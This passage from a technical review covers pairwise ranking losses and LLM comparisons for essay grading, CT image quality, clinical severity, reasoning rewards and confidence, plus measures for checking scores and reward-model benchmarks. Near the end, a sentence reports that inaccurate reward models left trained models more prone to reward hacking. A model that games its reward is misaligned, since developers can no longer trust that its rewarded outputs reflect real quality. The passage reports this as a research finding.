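| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.670 | 0.021 | 0.356 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.426 | 0.485 | 0.630 | 0.122 | 0.533 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.653 | 0.238 | 0.532 | 0.645 |

LCES did best in nine of ten cases. The exception was Mistral on TOEFL11, where reversing the order of the essays changed 51 per cent of its verdicts. Reversing the order changed 17 per cent of GPT-4o's verdicts on TOEFL11 and 10 per cent on ASAP. Using both orders raised Mistral's QWK on TOEFL11 from 0.510 to 0.536 but made almost no difference for the GPT models. This test compared using both orders with using only one, so it does not show whether recording contradictory verdicts as ties is better than dropping them.

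These language models were all released in 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may mark essays more accurately when asked for a score directly. Direct marking also needs only one call per essay, whereas comparing 5,000 pairs in both orders takes 10,000 calls.

Some of the advantage may also come from the way LCES turns scores into marks:

mark = lowest mark + (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (highest mark − lowest mark)

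This spreads the essays over the whole scale, which corrects for a language model that marks too harshly or uses only a few levels. But it also makes every other essay's mark depend on the weakest and strongest essays. On a scale from 0 to 4, essays with scores of −2, 0, 1 and 2 receive marks of 0, 2, 3 and 4. Adding a very weak essay with a score of −6 changes those marks to 2, 3, 3.5 and 4. Shibata and Miyamura acknowledge that the marks may be wrong when a class contains no very good or very bad essays. Their test collections contained a wide range of work, so this problem was less likely to appear than in a small class.

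Graders trained on marked essays for the same question were still more accurate. On ASAP, BERT reached 0.740 and NPCR, which compares each essay with up to 50 marked ones, reached 0.792. The best LCES result was 0.670, close to the 0.658 and 0.678 of two graders trained on essays for other questions. That result came from whichever of five language models scored highest on the test, so a school with no marked essays to help it choose a model might do slightly worse.

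### Comparisons with essays of known marks

*Rank-Then-Score* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares each essay with reference essays whose marks are known, so an essay's score does not depend on the rest of the class. It trains one language model as a ranker and another as a scorer. The ranker learns to output the number that labels the better essay, as an ordinary text-prediction task, so the method has no Bradley-Terry loss and no ranking score.

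To mark an essay, the system searches the scale in steps. For HSK, a Chinese language exam marked from 40 to 100, the reference essays have marks of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The search begins near the middle. If the essay ranks above the references at 70, the system moves to a higher mark. If the essay then ranks below those at 80, its mark probably lies between 70 and 80. Each step makes four comparisons, pairing the essay with two references in both orders. The scorer then receives the essay and the set of likely marks from the search, and decides the final mark.

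The scorer must also learn that the ranker can be wrong. Both models train on the same essays, so the ranker is nearly perfect on the training data, and a scorer trained on its outputs would rely on them too heavily. Cai and colleagues therefore added errors to the scorer's training data. This worked best when the likely marks in training were 15 percentage points less accurate than those the ranker produced on test essays.

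| Dataset and scorer | QWK, scorer alone | QWK, Rank-Then-Score |
|---|---|---|
| HSK, Qwen2 7B | 0.746 | 0.765 |
| ASAP, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.781 | 0.798 |
| ASAP, Mistral NeMo | 0.783 | 0.794 |

The gains are similar for both languages, but not all of them come from ranking, because the ranker also received ten measured features of each essay. Without these features, QWK on HSK was 0.751, so about three quarters of the gain disappeared. Adding features to the scorer as well reduced QWK to 0.719, which suggests that they help with comparing essays more than with marking them.

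NPCR scored 0.817 on ASAP, higher than Rank-Then-Score, but only 0.568 on HSK. In the LCES tests, it scored 0.792 on ASAP. The two papers used different test samples, so small differences between their results mean little.

Cai and colleagues also trained a single language model on both tasks. On HSK, training it to rank and then to score reduced QWK from 0.746 to 0.509, while the opposite order gave 0.752. The decline is much larger than the one in Pair2Score, perhaps because this model had to produce both kinds of answer as text with the same output layer. In both studies, training to rank before training to score did not reliably improve the grader. Rank-Then-Score works better because the scorer receives the result of the comparisons as an input, so its training cannot erase what the ranker has learned.

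### Choosing between the methods

A developer with thousands of marked answers should begin with an ordinary grader. Pairs formed from the same marks contain no new judgements, and there is only weak evidence that adding them helps. A lightly weighted pairwise loss is worth keeping only if it improves on using none (λ = 0) in tuning runs like those described earlier. A separate ranking stage takes more resources and is supported by less evidence.

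Predicting rubric levels first makes sense when teachers need to inspect or correct the reasons for a grade. The main drawback is that every dimension must be labelled. The ranking loss is optional in this design. If the feedback will tell students which dimensions need work, the developer should check the accuracy of each dimension separately, because the pairwise loss does not put different dimensions on a common scale.

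Comparisons by a language model are a good way to rank essays on a new question when none have been marked. Before giving marks, a teacher should grade a few dozen essays spread across that ranking. Shibata and Miyamura note that some manual marking is necessary anyway to check the results. The teacher can also use these graded essays to fit an increasing curve from scores to marks, which is safer than scaling the scores using only the best and worst essays.

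Reference essays suit an exam that uses the same questions and standards for successive groups of students, because a mark then depends much less on who else took the exam. With the extra comparisons, Cai and colleagues needed up to 12 seconds per essay, which is acceptable for an exam but slow for instant feedback. They chose their reference essays at random, and an unusually good one among those marked 70 could lower the marks of many students near that boundary.

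## Other scoring tasks: image quality, clinical severity, reasoning steps and confidence

In the grading studies, pairs formed from existing marks added little. Pairs of the same kind did more for medical images.

### CT image quality

A low-dose CT scan exposes the patient to less radiation but produces a noisier image. Demiroglu and colleagues trained a model to score such images from 0 to 4, using 1,000 scans that radiologists had rated. A rating of 1 means that diagnosis is impossible, and 4 means that the anatomy is clearly visible. For each untied pair in a batch, the loss is

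L = ln(1 + e^(−d/0.5))

where d is the score gap. With this temperature of 0.5, a gap of one level corresponds to an 88 per cent chance of winning, instead of 73. The model's last layer confines every score to the range from 0 to 4, which stops the scores from drifting.

The researchers also planned to include a squared-error term, but set its weight to 0 because the pairwise loss alone beat squared error alone in preliminary tests. They did not test the two losses together, which could work better than either alone. The table gives correlations with the radiologists' ratings on 300 test images.

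| Model | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with squared error | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.804 |
| Trained with the pairwise loss | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.830 |
| Best earlier challenge entry | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.844 |

If no ratings were tied, a Kendall correlation of 0.830 would mean that the model orders 91.5 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 90.2 per cent for squared error. The gain is small, but the choice of loss mattered more than the text instruction the model also receives. Switching to squared error lowered the sum of the three correlations by 0.056, while replacing the clinical instruction with one about flowers in a spring garden lowered it by 0.033. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

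Halving every score would leave all three correlations unchanged, so they do not measure whether the scores are on the right scale. The researchers trained five models on different parts of the data. They found that the ranking loss can overfit to the order, so they kept the model with the lowest average error on held-out ratings, which does depend on scale.

### Severity of schizophrenia from speech

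Clinics with few staff need to know which patients to see first. *Speech-Based Prioritization for Schizophrenia Intervention* (Premananth, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) used 140 recorded interviews with 39 people, some of them healthy. Clinicians had rated each person's symptoms on a standard psychiatric scale, with totals from 19 to 62.

A neural network takes speech features from two interviews and outputs the probability p that the first person's symptoms are more severe. Training excludes pairs with equal totals, and the loss for each remaining pair is −ln p if the first person has the higher total and −ln(1 − p) otherwise. This loss resembles the pairwise logistic loss, but the network computes p from both interviews together instead of from two separate scores, so it cannot score one interview alone. After training, the network compares every pair of test interviews, and a Bradley-Terry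 fit turns the predicted winners into scores.

The researchers compared this method with an earlier regression model that predicts the total directly. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual severity.

| Share of the data used | Regression | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.688 | 0.677 |
| 90% | 0.643 | 0.647 |
| 80% | 0.613 | 0.655 |
| 70% | 0.629 | 0.638 |

With all the data, each test set has only about 47 interviews, so a correlation of 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.08, which is larger than any difference in the table.

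The paper relies more on NDCG, on which comparisons scored higher at every data size. Its NDCG formula uses each interview's severity total as its value. With totals between 19 and 62, even the worst possible order would score above 0.7 under this formula. But the reported values range from 0.47 to 0.66, so the researchers must have calculated them some other way.

The best evidence for the method is that it missed fewer severe cases. Among the interviews in the most severe third, the regression model placed an average of 3.67 outside that third, and the comparison model about one. These errors matter when a clinic can see only some of its patients, but the study included so few people that the result needs repeating.

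### Whole reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out their working, called a trace, before they answer. A program can check the final answer to many mathematics problems, but it cannot distinguish a clear solution from a rambling one that reaches the same answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a reward model to make this distinction. They kept only traces with correct answers, so correctness could not determine which trace in a pair ranked higher.

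A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced the ordering. It mapped how the steps in each trace depended on one another, then compared the two traces for efficiency and soundness, in overall structure and in individual steps. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and kept only pairs with a consistent winner. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 103,000 pairs with the plain pairwise logistic loss. It agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 88.6 per cent of 1,497 held-out pairs, which also excluded doubtful cases.

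Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 traces by another language model raised accuracy on AIME24, a mathematics competition, from 44.7 to 64.0 per cent. The reward model's training data contained no traces with wrong answers, so poorly organised working seems to be a sign of wrong answers too.

The researchers also used the score s in reinforcement learning, with the reward

r = v × (0.8 + 0.2 σ(s))

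where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer always gets 0, however elegant its working, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1. The training method compares several responses to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If all the answers are correct, v alone gives them equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the question. The trace score separates them.

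Dividing by the standard deviation also removes much of the information in the score gaps. In a group of two correct responses, the higher-scoring one gets the same advantage whether the gap is 0.1 or 3, so the reward model needs to provide little more than their order.

Across three language models, adding the trace score raised average results on science and mathematics benchmarks by 2.0 to 3.9 points over checking the answer alone. It also beat a reward model that scores individual steps by 1.0 to 2.4 points. The step-scoring model had different training data, and the study did not train a regression model on its own labels, so the results don't show whether the pairwise loss caused the gains.

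*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly separates correctness from quality for coding agents. The agent compares two of its own attempts only if both passed or both failed the tests, and grades each preference as slight, clear or strong.

### Single reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers usually train it as a classifier, with cross-entropy on labels that mark each step as correct or wrong. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) instead trains it to rank the steps within a solution.

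The value of a reasoning step, Q, is defined as the log-odds of reaching the right answer from that point. It should rise with each correct step, because there are fewer steps left in which to make a mistake. For example, if every remaining step has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal error, the chance of success is 73 per cent with three steps left and 90 per cent with one left. The value should fall sharply at the first mistake.

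For the correct step at position t, the loss is

−ln [e^(Qₜ) / (Σ e^(Q_c) + Σ e^(Q_w + ζ))]

The first sum covers the starting point and all correct steps up to and including t, and the second covers all wrong steps. The loss adds the margin ζ to the scores of wrong steps, so training pushes those scores further down. The starting point has a fixed value of 0 and its own term in the loss. With one wrong step, that term is −ln σ(0 − Q_w − ζ), which is the pairwise loss with a margin.

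The fixed starting value anchors the scores. The loss compares steps only within one solution, but the model is later used to choose between solutions by comparing the lowest step score in each. Without an anchor, the scores of two solutions could have different baselines.

The researchers trained each version on the same public dataset of about 440,000 solutions, then used each one to pick the best of 128 solutions to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The version without a margin comes from a separate experiment that left out the longest solutions, about a ninth of the data.

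| Model that wrote the solutions | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Ranking, ζ = 0 | Ranking, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 38.4 | 42.0 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| MuggleMath 13B | 34.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.0 | 39.8 | 46.6 | 47.8 |

Ranking with a margin of 4 beat cross-entropy by 2 to 8 points. The paper's headline gain of 11.6 points comes from using a margin of 2 on the Llama solutions. On the MuggleMath solutions, the same margin scored 2 points below cross-entropy. Without a margin, ranking scored 5.6 and 9 points below cross-entropy on the two weaker models' solutions. Most of the benefit on those solutions came from forcing a wide gap between correct and wrong steps rather than from ranking itself.

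Every step after the first error is also labelled wrong in the dataset, without being checked. If these labels are unreliable, ranking the steps against one another can lower accuracy even when the order is correct in theory. When Li and Li added terms that ranked them this way, with a margin of 4, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 4.4 points.

One solution in the paper contains an algebra mistake at its fourth step. At that step, the cross-entropy model's estimated chance of success fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while the ranking model's fell from 0.48 to 0.004. The ranking model's larger drop makes the error easier to find. But the margin lowers the scores of wrong steps by an amount the developer chose, so 0.004 should not be read as a probability.

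*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) gives reasoning steps graded values without ranking them. It estimates each step's chance of success from sampled continuations and uses that estimate as a soft target in a cross-entropy loss. This suits a system that needs a cut-off, because the score remains a probability.

### Confidence in answers

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for clicked ads, is usually used to test how well these scores rank right answers above wrong ones. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) computes it over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, counting ties as half. A pairwise loss on such pairs therefore trains almost exactly what AUROC measures, which is the order of the scores and not whether they are calibrated as probabilities.

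Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, apply a pairwise loss to AI judges. The item is a judge's verdict on which of two responses is better, and the verdict counts as right if a human agrees. A small network turns the judge's probabilities under many different prompts into a confidence c between 0 and 1. For each pair of a right verdict and a wrong one, the loss is

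L = ln(1 + e^(−(c_right − c_wrong − γ)/0.1))

Training also sets the margin γ, which the ranking loss pushes down and a penalty proportional to 1/γ pushes up. The table gives AUROC averaged over three judges and four datasets.

| Source of the confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The judge's own probability | 0.614 |
| Average over simulated annotators | 0.642 |
| Trained network, no margin | 0.666 |
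| Trained network, with margin | 0.706 |

The first two methods involve no training, and the researchers did not train the same network simply to classify verdicts as right or wrong. The results therefore favour the margin but cannot show that ranking beats classification. The method also needs a lot of computation. It runs the judge 155 times per verdict, once for every non-empty subset of the five examples from each of five simulated annotators.

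The intended use needs only the order of the confidence scores, because 500 verdicts with human labels set the threshold. The system accepts verdicts above it and sends the rest to a stronger judge. The aim was for accepted verdicts to agree with humans at least 85 per cent of the time in at least 90 per cent of runs. With the better of two sequences of judges, the trained confidence met this target on two datasets, reaching 85 per cent agreement in 95 and 93 per cent of runs, but missed it on the other two, at 79 and 52 per cent of runs. It still did better than every alternative.

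Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, use ranking to deal with a particular fault in models that answer questions about images. Such a model may answer from the question alone and ignore the picture. The researchers therefore ran each model twice, once with the real image and once with a black one, and trained a small network to predict from the model's internal representation whether its answer was right. For each correct answer, the ranking loss is

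max(0, γ − (c_real − c_black))

The ranking loss is zero once confidence with the real image exceeds confidence with the black image by the margin γ. Cross-entropy and a squared-error penalty on the real-image confidence keep the scores on the probability scale. In tests with five models, the method had the lowest average calibration error, 7.1 per cent, and the highest average AUROC, 0.786. It had the best AUROC for all five models and the best calibration for three.

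Other researchers train language models to state their own confidence. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several solutions to the same question and uses a margin loss to give the better ones higher confidence. Comparing solutions to the same question keeps difficulty fixed, but users who see one answer per question need confidence that is comparable across questions. There are also no pairs of right and wrong answers for a question if every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong.

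*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the order of confidence values across answers. It also counters the model's tendency to repeat a few values by rewarding those that are rare in the batch. That reward alone would encourage variety unrelated to accuracy, so it works only alongside a reward for correct ordering.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains confidence without ranking. It adds a reward term that penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest when the confidence equals the true chance of being right. This is more direct than ranking when people will read the confidence as a probability.

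### Comparisons that only need adding up

Some systems have a language model compare items and use a Bradley-Terry fit only to combine the verdicts into one score per item, which is the older use of Bradley-Terry. Because no scoring model is trained on the verdicts, a new item has no score until the language model has compared it with others. LCES, by contrast, trained a network that could score new essays.

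Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, obtained confidence scores by showing a language model two questions with its own answers and asking which answer it was more confident about. For each question, they ran up to 15 of these comparisons against randomly chosen others. They measured average accuracy as the model withheld more and more of its least confident answers.

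| Method | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a confidence from 0 to 1 | 0.762 | 0.840 |
| Combining 15 sampled answers and confidences | 0.774 | 0.854 |
| Comparisons with a Bradley-Terry fit | 0.821 | 0.868 |

Elo ratings and TrueSkill, a rating system that also tracks uncertainty, gave nearly the same results as Bradley-Terry. When GPT-4o compared the questions without seeing its answers, the figure with Elo ratings fell from 0.872 to 0.819, so it was judging more than the difficulty of the questions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparisons were 0.1 points worse than combining sampled answers. All five models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may state their confidence better. The final scores are rescaled so that the lowest in the pool is 0 and the highest is 1, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of being right.

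Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, ranked requests for time on instruments at a neutron source in Tennessee. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared every pair of proposals in each of 20 rounds, with ties counted as half a win. The resulting rankings correlated with those of human reviewers at about 0.2 to 0.8. Those figures are slightly too high, because the researchers broke ties in each ranking using the scores from the other.

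The paper also checks whether highly ranked proposals led to more publications, using a measure on which an uninformative ranking would score about 0.5. The AI ranking scored 0.481 on one instrument and 0.542 on another, and the human ranking scored 0.474 and 0.514. The paper concludes that the AI did no worse than people, but neither ranking predicted publications much better than chance. The AI's clearest advantage is its lower cost. At the paper's estimates of $0.0046 per comparison and $54.90 per human review, comparing all 780 pairs of 40 proposals costs about $3.60, while three human reviews of each proposal cost about $6,600.

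When a judge compares every pair once, the Bradley-Terry fit does not affect the ranking. The fitted scores satisfy

wins of item i = Σⱼ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other items. An item with a higher score has a higher expected number of wins, so sorting by score gives the same order as counting wins. This applies to the neutron proposals and to the schizophrenia interviews. The fit becomes useful when items have faced different opponents, because a win over a strong item then counts for more.

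In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) use the LLM judge's probability for each verdict as a soft target in the Bradley-Terry fit, which keeps the difference between a narrow win and a clear one. With many texts to rank, 2 per cent of the comparisons gave results similar to using all of them. For 500 texts, that means about 2,500 comparisons instead of 124,750.

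The fit also corrects for a judge's preference for the text it sees first. If the judge gives the first text an average probability of 60 per cent over random pairs, the fit adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to the score gap in that text's favour, so it predicts 60 per cent for the first of two equally good texts. This takes one call per pair, whereas showing each pair in both orders takes two.

### What the successful cases share

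The CT and step-ranking studies provide the best evidence for ranking losses in these tasks, because they compare different losses on the same labels. In both, a model can do well on the tests by ordering items correctly, even if its scores are inaccurate. *Learning to Rank for Selected Configuration Interaction* (2026) applies the plain pairwise logistic loss to a similar problem in quantum chemistry, finding the most important components of a molecule's wave function. The calculation keeps only the top components, so it does not need an accurate score for each one.

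Where the absolute level of the score matters, the successful systems set it using something other than the comparisons, such as the fixed starting value in step ranking, the labelled verdicts that set a judge's threshold, or the cross-entropy term in the image-question study. Several also use pairs that differ mainly in the quality being measured. For example, comparing only correct traces removes the influence of correctness, and comparing a real image with a black one isolates the image's contribution.

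The size of the margin deserves as much attention as the decision to use a ranking loss. In step ranking, a margin of 4 beat cross-entropy on solutions from all three models, but a margin of 0 did worse than cross-entropy on two of the three, and a margin of 16 did worse on all three. Before adopting a ranking loss, a developer should therefore tune it and compare it with an equally well-tuned classifier.

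## Checking the scores and tracing faults

When a developer compares a ranking loss with a classifier, or one margin with another, which one performs better can depend on the measure used. Order agreement, scale calibration and probability calibration each need a separate measure.

### Measures of order and scale

Pairwise accuracy tests order. With i as the higher-labelled item in each pair of the pair set P,

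pairwise accuracy = (number of pairs with sᵢ > sⱼ) / |P|

Random scores give a pairwise accuracy of 50 per cent. This formula counts ties as errors, while some code counts them as half correct. Rounding creates many ties, so it is best to calculate accuracy before rounding.

Kendall's tau, in the version that allows for ties, is

τ = (C − D) / √(U × V)

where C is the number of pairs in the right order, D the number in the wrong order, U the number with different labels and V the number with different scores. Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1.

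Three measures test scale. The simplest is the mean score of the items at each level. Mean absolute error is Σ|sᵢ − yᵢ| / N, where yᵢ is the label and N the number of items. Quadratic weighted kappa compares grades, so it needs rounded scores:

QWK = 1 − Σ (a − b)² Oₐᵦ / Σ (a − b)² Eₐᵦ

Oₐᵦ is the number of items with label a and grade b. Eₐᵦ is the number expected by chance, which is the number labelled a times the number graded b, divided by N. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

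Suppose a test set has 10, 20 and 30 items at levels 0, 1 and 2, and a model scores the items at those levels 0, 0.24 and 2. Training with a pairwise loss on bounded scores converges to these values when level 2 is three times as common as level 0.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 |
| Mean score at levels 0, 1 and 2 | 0, 0.24 and 2 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.25 |
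| Exact accuracy after rounding | 67% |
| QWK after rounding | 0.80 |

All 1,100 untied pairs are in the right order. Rounding turns 0.24 into 0, so the 20 level-1 items get the wrong grade and 40 of 60 grades are correct. For QWK, the observed penalty is 20 × 1² = 20. The model grades 30 items 0 and 30 items 2, so the penalty expected by chance is 100. QWK is therefore 1 − 20/100 = 0.80.

That is about what the best graders reach on the ASAP essays, yet this model never awards level 1. Confusing levels 0 and 2 accounts for 80 of the 100 points of expected penalty, so most of a model's credit comes from telling the extremes apart. Exact accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure the size of errors. A grader that swapped ten items at level 0 with ten at level 2 and got the rest right would also have 67 per cent accuracy, but its QWK would be −0.20. Pairwise accuracy doesn't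 reveal the problem, but it does show that a curve fitted afterwards can correct every grade.

Kendall's tau can also mislead. If the scores within each level differed slightly, as they usually do, V would rise from 1,100 to 1,770 and τ would fall to 0.79, even though no pair would be in the wrong order.

The mean score at each level can mislead when the labels are noisy. Suppose two essays reach level 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and a model scores them exactly 0.9 and 0.5. If each essay has the same large number of labels, the mean score is about 0.76 for the level 1 labels and 0.57 for the level 0 labels, even though both scores are correct. A developer should therefore also group items by score and check that each group's mean label matches its mean score.

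### Testing predicted probabilities

A reliability table compares predicted win rates with observed ones. For each pair, the developer calculates the higher-scored item's predicted chance of winning as σ(d), or σ(d/τ) if training used a temperature τ. The developer then groups pairs with similar predictions and counts how often the higher-scored item won. The outcomes have to come from real comparisons, not from pairs formed from labels.

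Suppose readers compare the 1,100 pairs from the example. They prefer the higher-level item 73 per cent of the time when the levels differ by one, and 88 per cent when the levels differ by two.

| Levels compared | Pairs | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 200 | 56% | 73% |
| 1 and 2 | 600 | 85% | 73% |
| 0 and 2 | 300 | 88% | 88% |

Expected calibration error averages the differences, weighted by the size of each group:

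ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |predicted_g − observed_g|

Here n_g is the number of pairs in group g and N is the total number of pairs. The result is about 10 percentage points. Comparing only the overall averages (81 per cent predicted, 77 per cent observed) would miss most of this error, because the errors in the first two rows partly cancel.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so perfect predictions score 0. Unlike calibration error, it also penalises a model that always predicts 50 per cent, which scores 0.25. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes the Brier score in its benchmark, PPE, to detect overconfident reward models.

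### Designing the test

The data should be split into training and test sets before items are paired. Hallaç and Oğul split their essays first and formed pairs only within each set. If they had split the pairs at random instead, with five comparisons per essay and 80 per cent of pairs in training, more than 99 per cent of test pairs would have consisted of two essays that also appeared in training. A grader meant for new questions needs to be tested on questions left out of training entirely.

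The 1,100 pairs above come from only 60 items, so a developer should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole items, or whole questions, and recalculating the measure each time.

Overall pairwise accuracy depends on the mix of label gaps in the test pairs. Suppose a model correctly orders 70 per cent of pairs whose labels differ by one level and 95 per cent of pairs whose labels differ by two. Its accuracy is 77 per cent on the 1,100 pairs, 83 per cent on an even mix of the two gaps, and 95 per cent when the minimum gap is two levels. Reporting accuracy separately for each label gap makes models comparable across test sets.

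Pairs from the same question and pairs across questions also need separate results, and QWK needs to be computed within each question as well as overall. In the earlier batch, the hard question's four answers are split between levels 0 and 1, and the easy question's four are split between levels 1 and 2. A model that ignores the answers and grades everything on the hard question 0 and everything on the easy question 2 has a QWK of 0.67 over all eight answers, but 0 within each question.

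Human agreement shows how much accuracy is possible. If two annotators each order 85 per cent of pairs correctly and make independent errors, they agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 per cent of pairs. A model that matches one annotator's choices on 74.5 per cent of pairs is then as accurate as the other annotator, and a perfect model would match only 85 per cent. But if the model has learned the annotators' shared biases, its agreement with them overstates its accuracy.

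Results also vary between runs. Hallaç and Oğul changed the random seed whenever they changed the test fold, and their baseline's QWK ranged from 0.588 to 0.709 over 15 runs on three traits. Two methods should therefore be compared on the same fold with the same seed. Using several seeds per fold would also separate the effect of the seed from the difficulty of the fold. The stopping point, loss weight, temperature, margin and calibration curve should be chosen on validation data, with the test set kept for one final comparison.

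### Common faults

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The average score drifts while pairwise accuracy stays steady | The loss ignores a constant added to every score | Add anchor items or a loss on the labels |
| Gaps keep widening and the held-out loss rises | Pairs with a certain winner have no finite best gap | Stop when the held-out loss rises, use soft targets or penalise large scores |
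| The middle level's mean score is close to a neighbour's | Bounded scores and uneven label frequencies | Lower the temperature, add cross-entropy or fit a curve afterwards |
| The loss is zero or invalid on some batches | Every item in the batch has the same label | Leave these batches out of the average, log the number of pairs and use larger batches |
| Pairwise accuracy is high but QWK is low | The scores are not on the label scale | Fit an increasing curve to held-out labels |
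| Accuracy is much lower when the better item is shorter | The model relies on length | Add pairs of equal length and pairs with a shorter winner |
| Accuracy is high across questions but near 50 per cent within them | The model recognises the question | Train on pairs from the same question |
| Errors are concentrated among nearly identical responses | Similar representations produce weak gradients | Weight pairs by distance, as NormBT does |

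The second fault is easy to mistake for the scores ordering pairs less accurately. In the earlier example of nine pairs with a gap of 3 and one with a gap of −3, doubling every score raises the average loss from 0.35 to 0.60, but pairwise accuracy stays at 90 per cent.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, add the average squared score to the loss, which limits both drift in the scores and the widening of gaps between them. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which would reward large scores and is presumably a misprint.) The penalty also distorts the predicted probabilities. With a weight of 1, two responses that are always ranked in the same order settle at a score gap of only 0.67, which corresponds to a 66 per cent probability that the preferred response wins. With a weight of 0.01, the gap is 3.9 and the probability is 98 per cent.

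Length can distort a benchmark as well as a model. On PPE's coding pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect program, a baseline that prefers the longer response was right only 31 per cent of the time. Preferring the shorter one would have been right about 69 per cent of the time, and only one of the 15 other models that Frick and colleagues list did better. Measuring accuracy separately on pairs where the winner is longer and pairs where it is shorter reveals this shortcut.

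### Does pairwise accuracy predict the quality of the trained model?

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is an easily measured proxy for the quality of the responses it selects or trains a language model to produce. This accuracy predicts quality well in best-of-n sampling but much less well in reinforcement learning.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tests. This is plausible because most of the benchmark involves picking one correct response out of four, which is nearly the same task.

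They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to results close to the DPO version's, so the benchmark distinguished only the weakest ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide a later decline.

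The link was stronger in a simulation by Wen and colleagues. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, and used each in turn as a substitute for human judgement. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with results from PPO. These reward models differed only in how noisy their labels were, while published ones also differ in their base models and training data, which may be why accuracy predicts less about them.

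One reason for the weaker link is that accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its score is above the average for its prompt, and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference. If all the likely responses have almost the same score, the language model barely changes, even if they are ranked perfectly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training takes at least a time proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores among the language model's own responses. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

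They tested this with six reward models, after putting the scores on a common scale. One was built to have perfect accuracy but had a variance of only 0.11, and it improved the language model more slowly than less accurate reward models with variances of up to 0.63. After one pass through the prompts, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the model built to be perfectly accurate and is not a general rule. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with improvement, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, where inaccurate reward models were more prone to reward hacking.

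RewardBench 2 tests score gaps with questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The gap between correct and incorrect answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. A reward model passes if it scores two correct answers 3 and 2.8 and a wrong one 1. It fails if it scores the second correct answer 1.2 instead, even though the order is still right.

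Some ordering errors also do little harm. Suppose the better of two responses scores 0.2, the worse one 0.4, and the average for the prompt is 0.5. Both are below average, so training makes both less likely. If the average were 0.3, training would make the worse response more likely. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, therefore count an error only if the worse response scores at least as high as both the better response and the average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. Their measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with improvement were below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement much less well than accuracy on the prompts used in training.

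The choice of test pairs can matter as much as the formula. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of testing 14 reward models on mathematics problems. They measured how far each reward model's scores diverged from true accuracy as it chose among increasing numbers of solutions, up to 1,024. The table shows how much of the variation in this divergence each kind of test explained for one language model.

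| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Variation explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a human | One, from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
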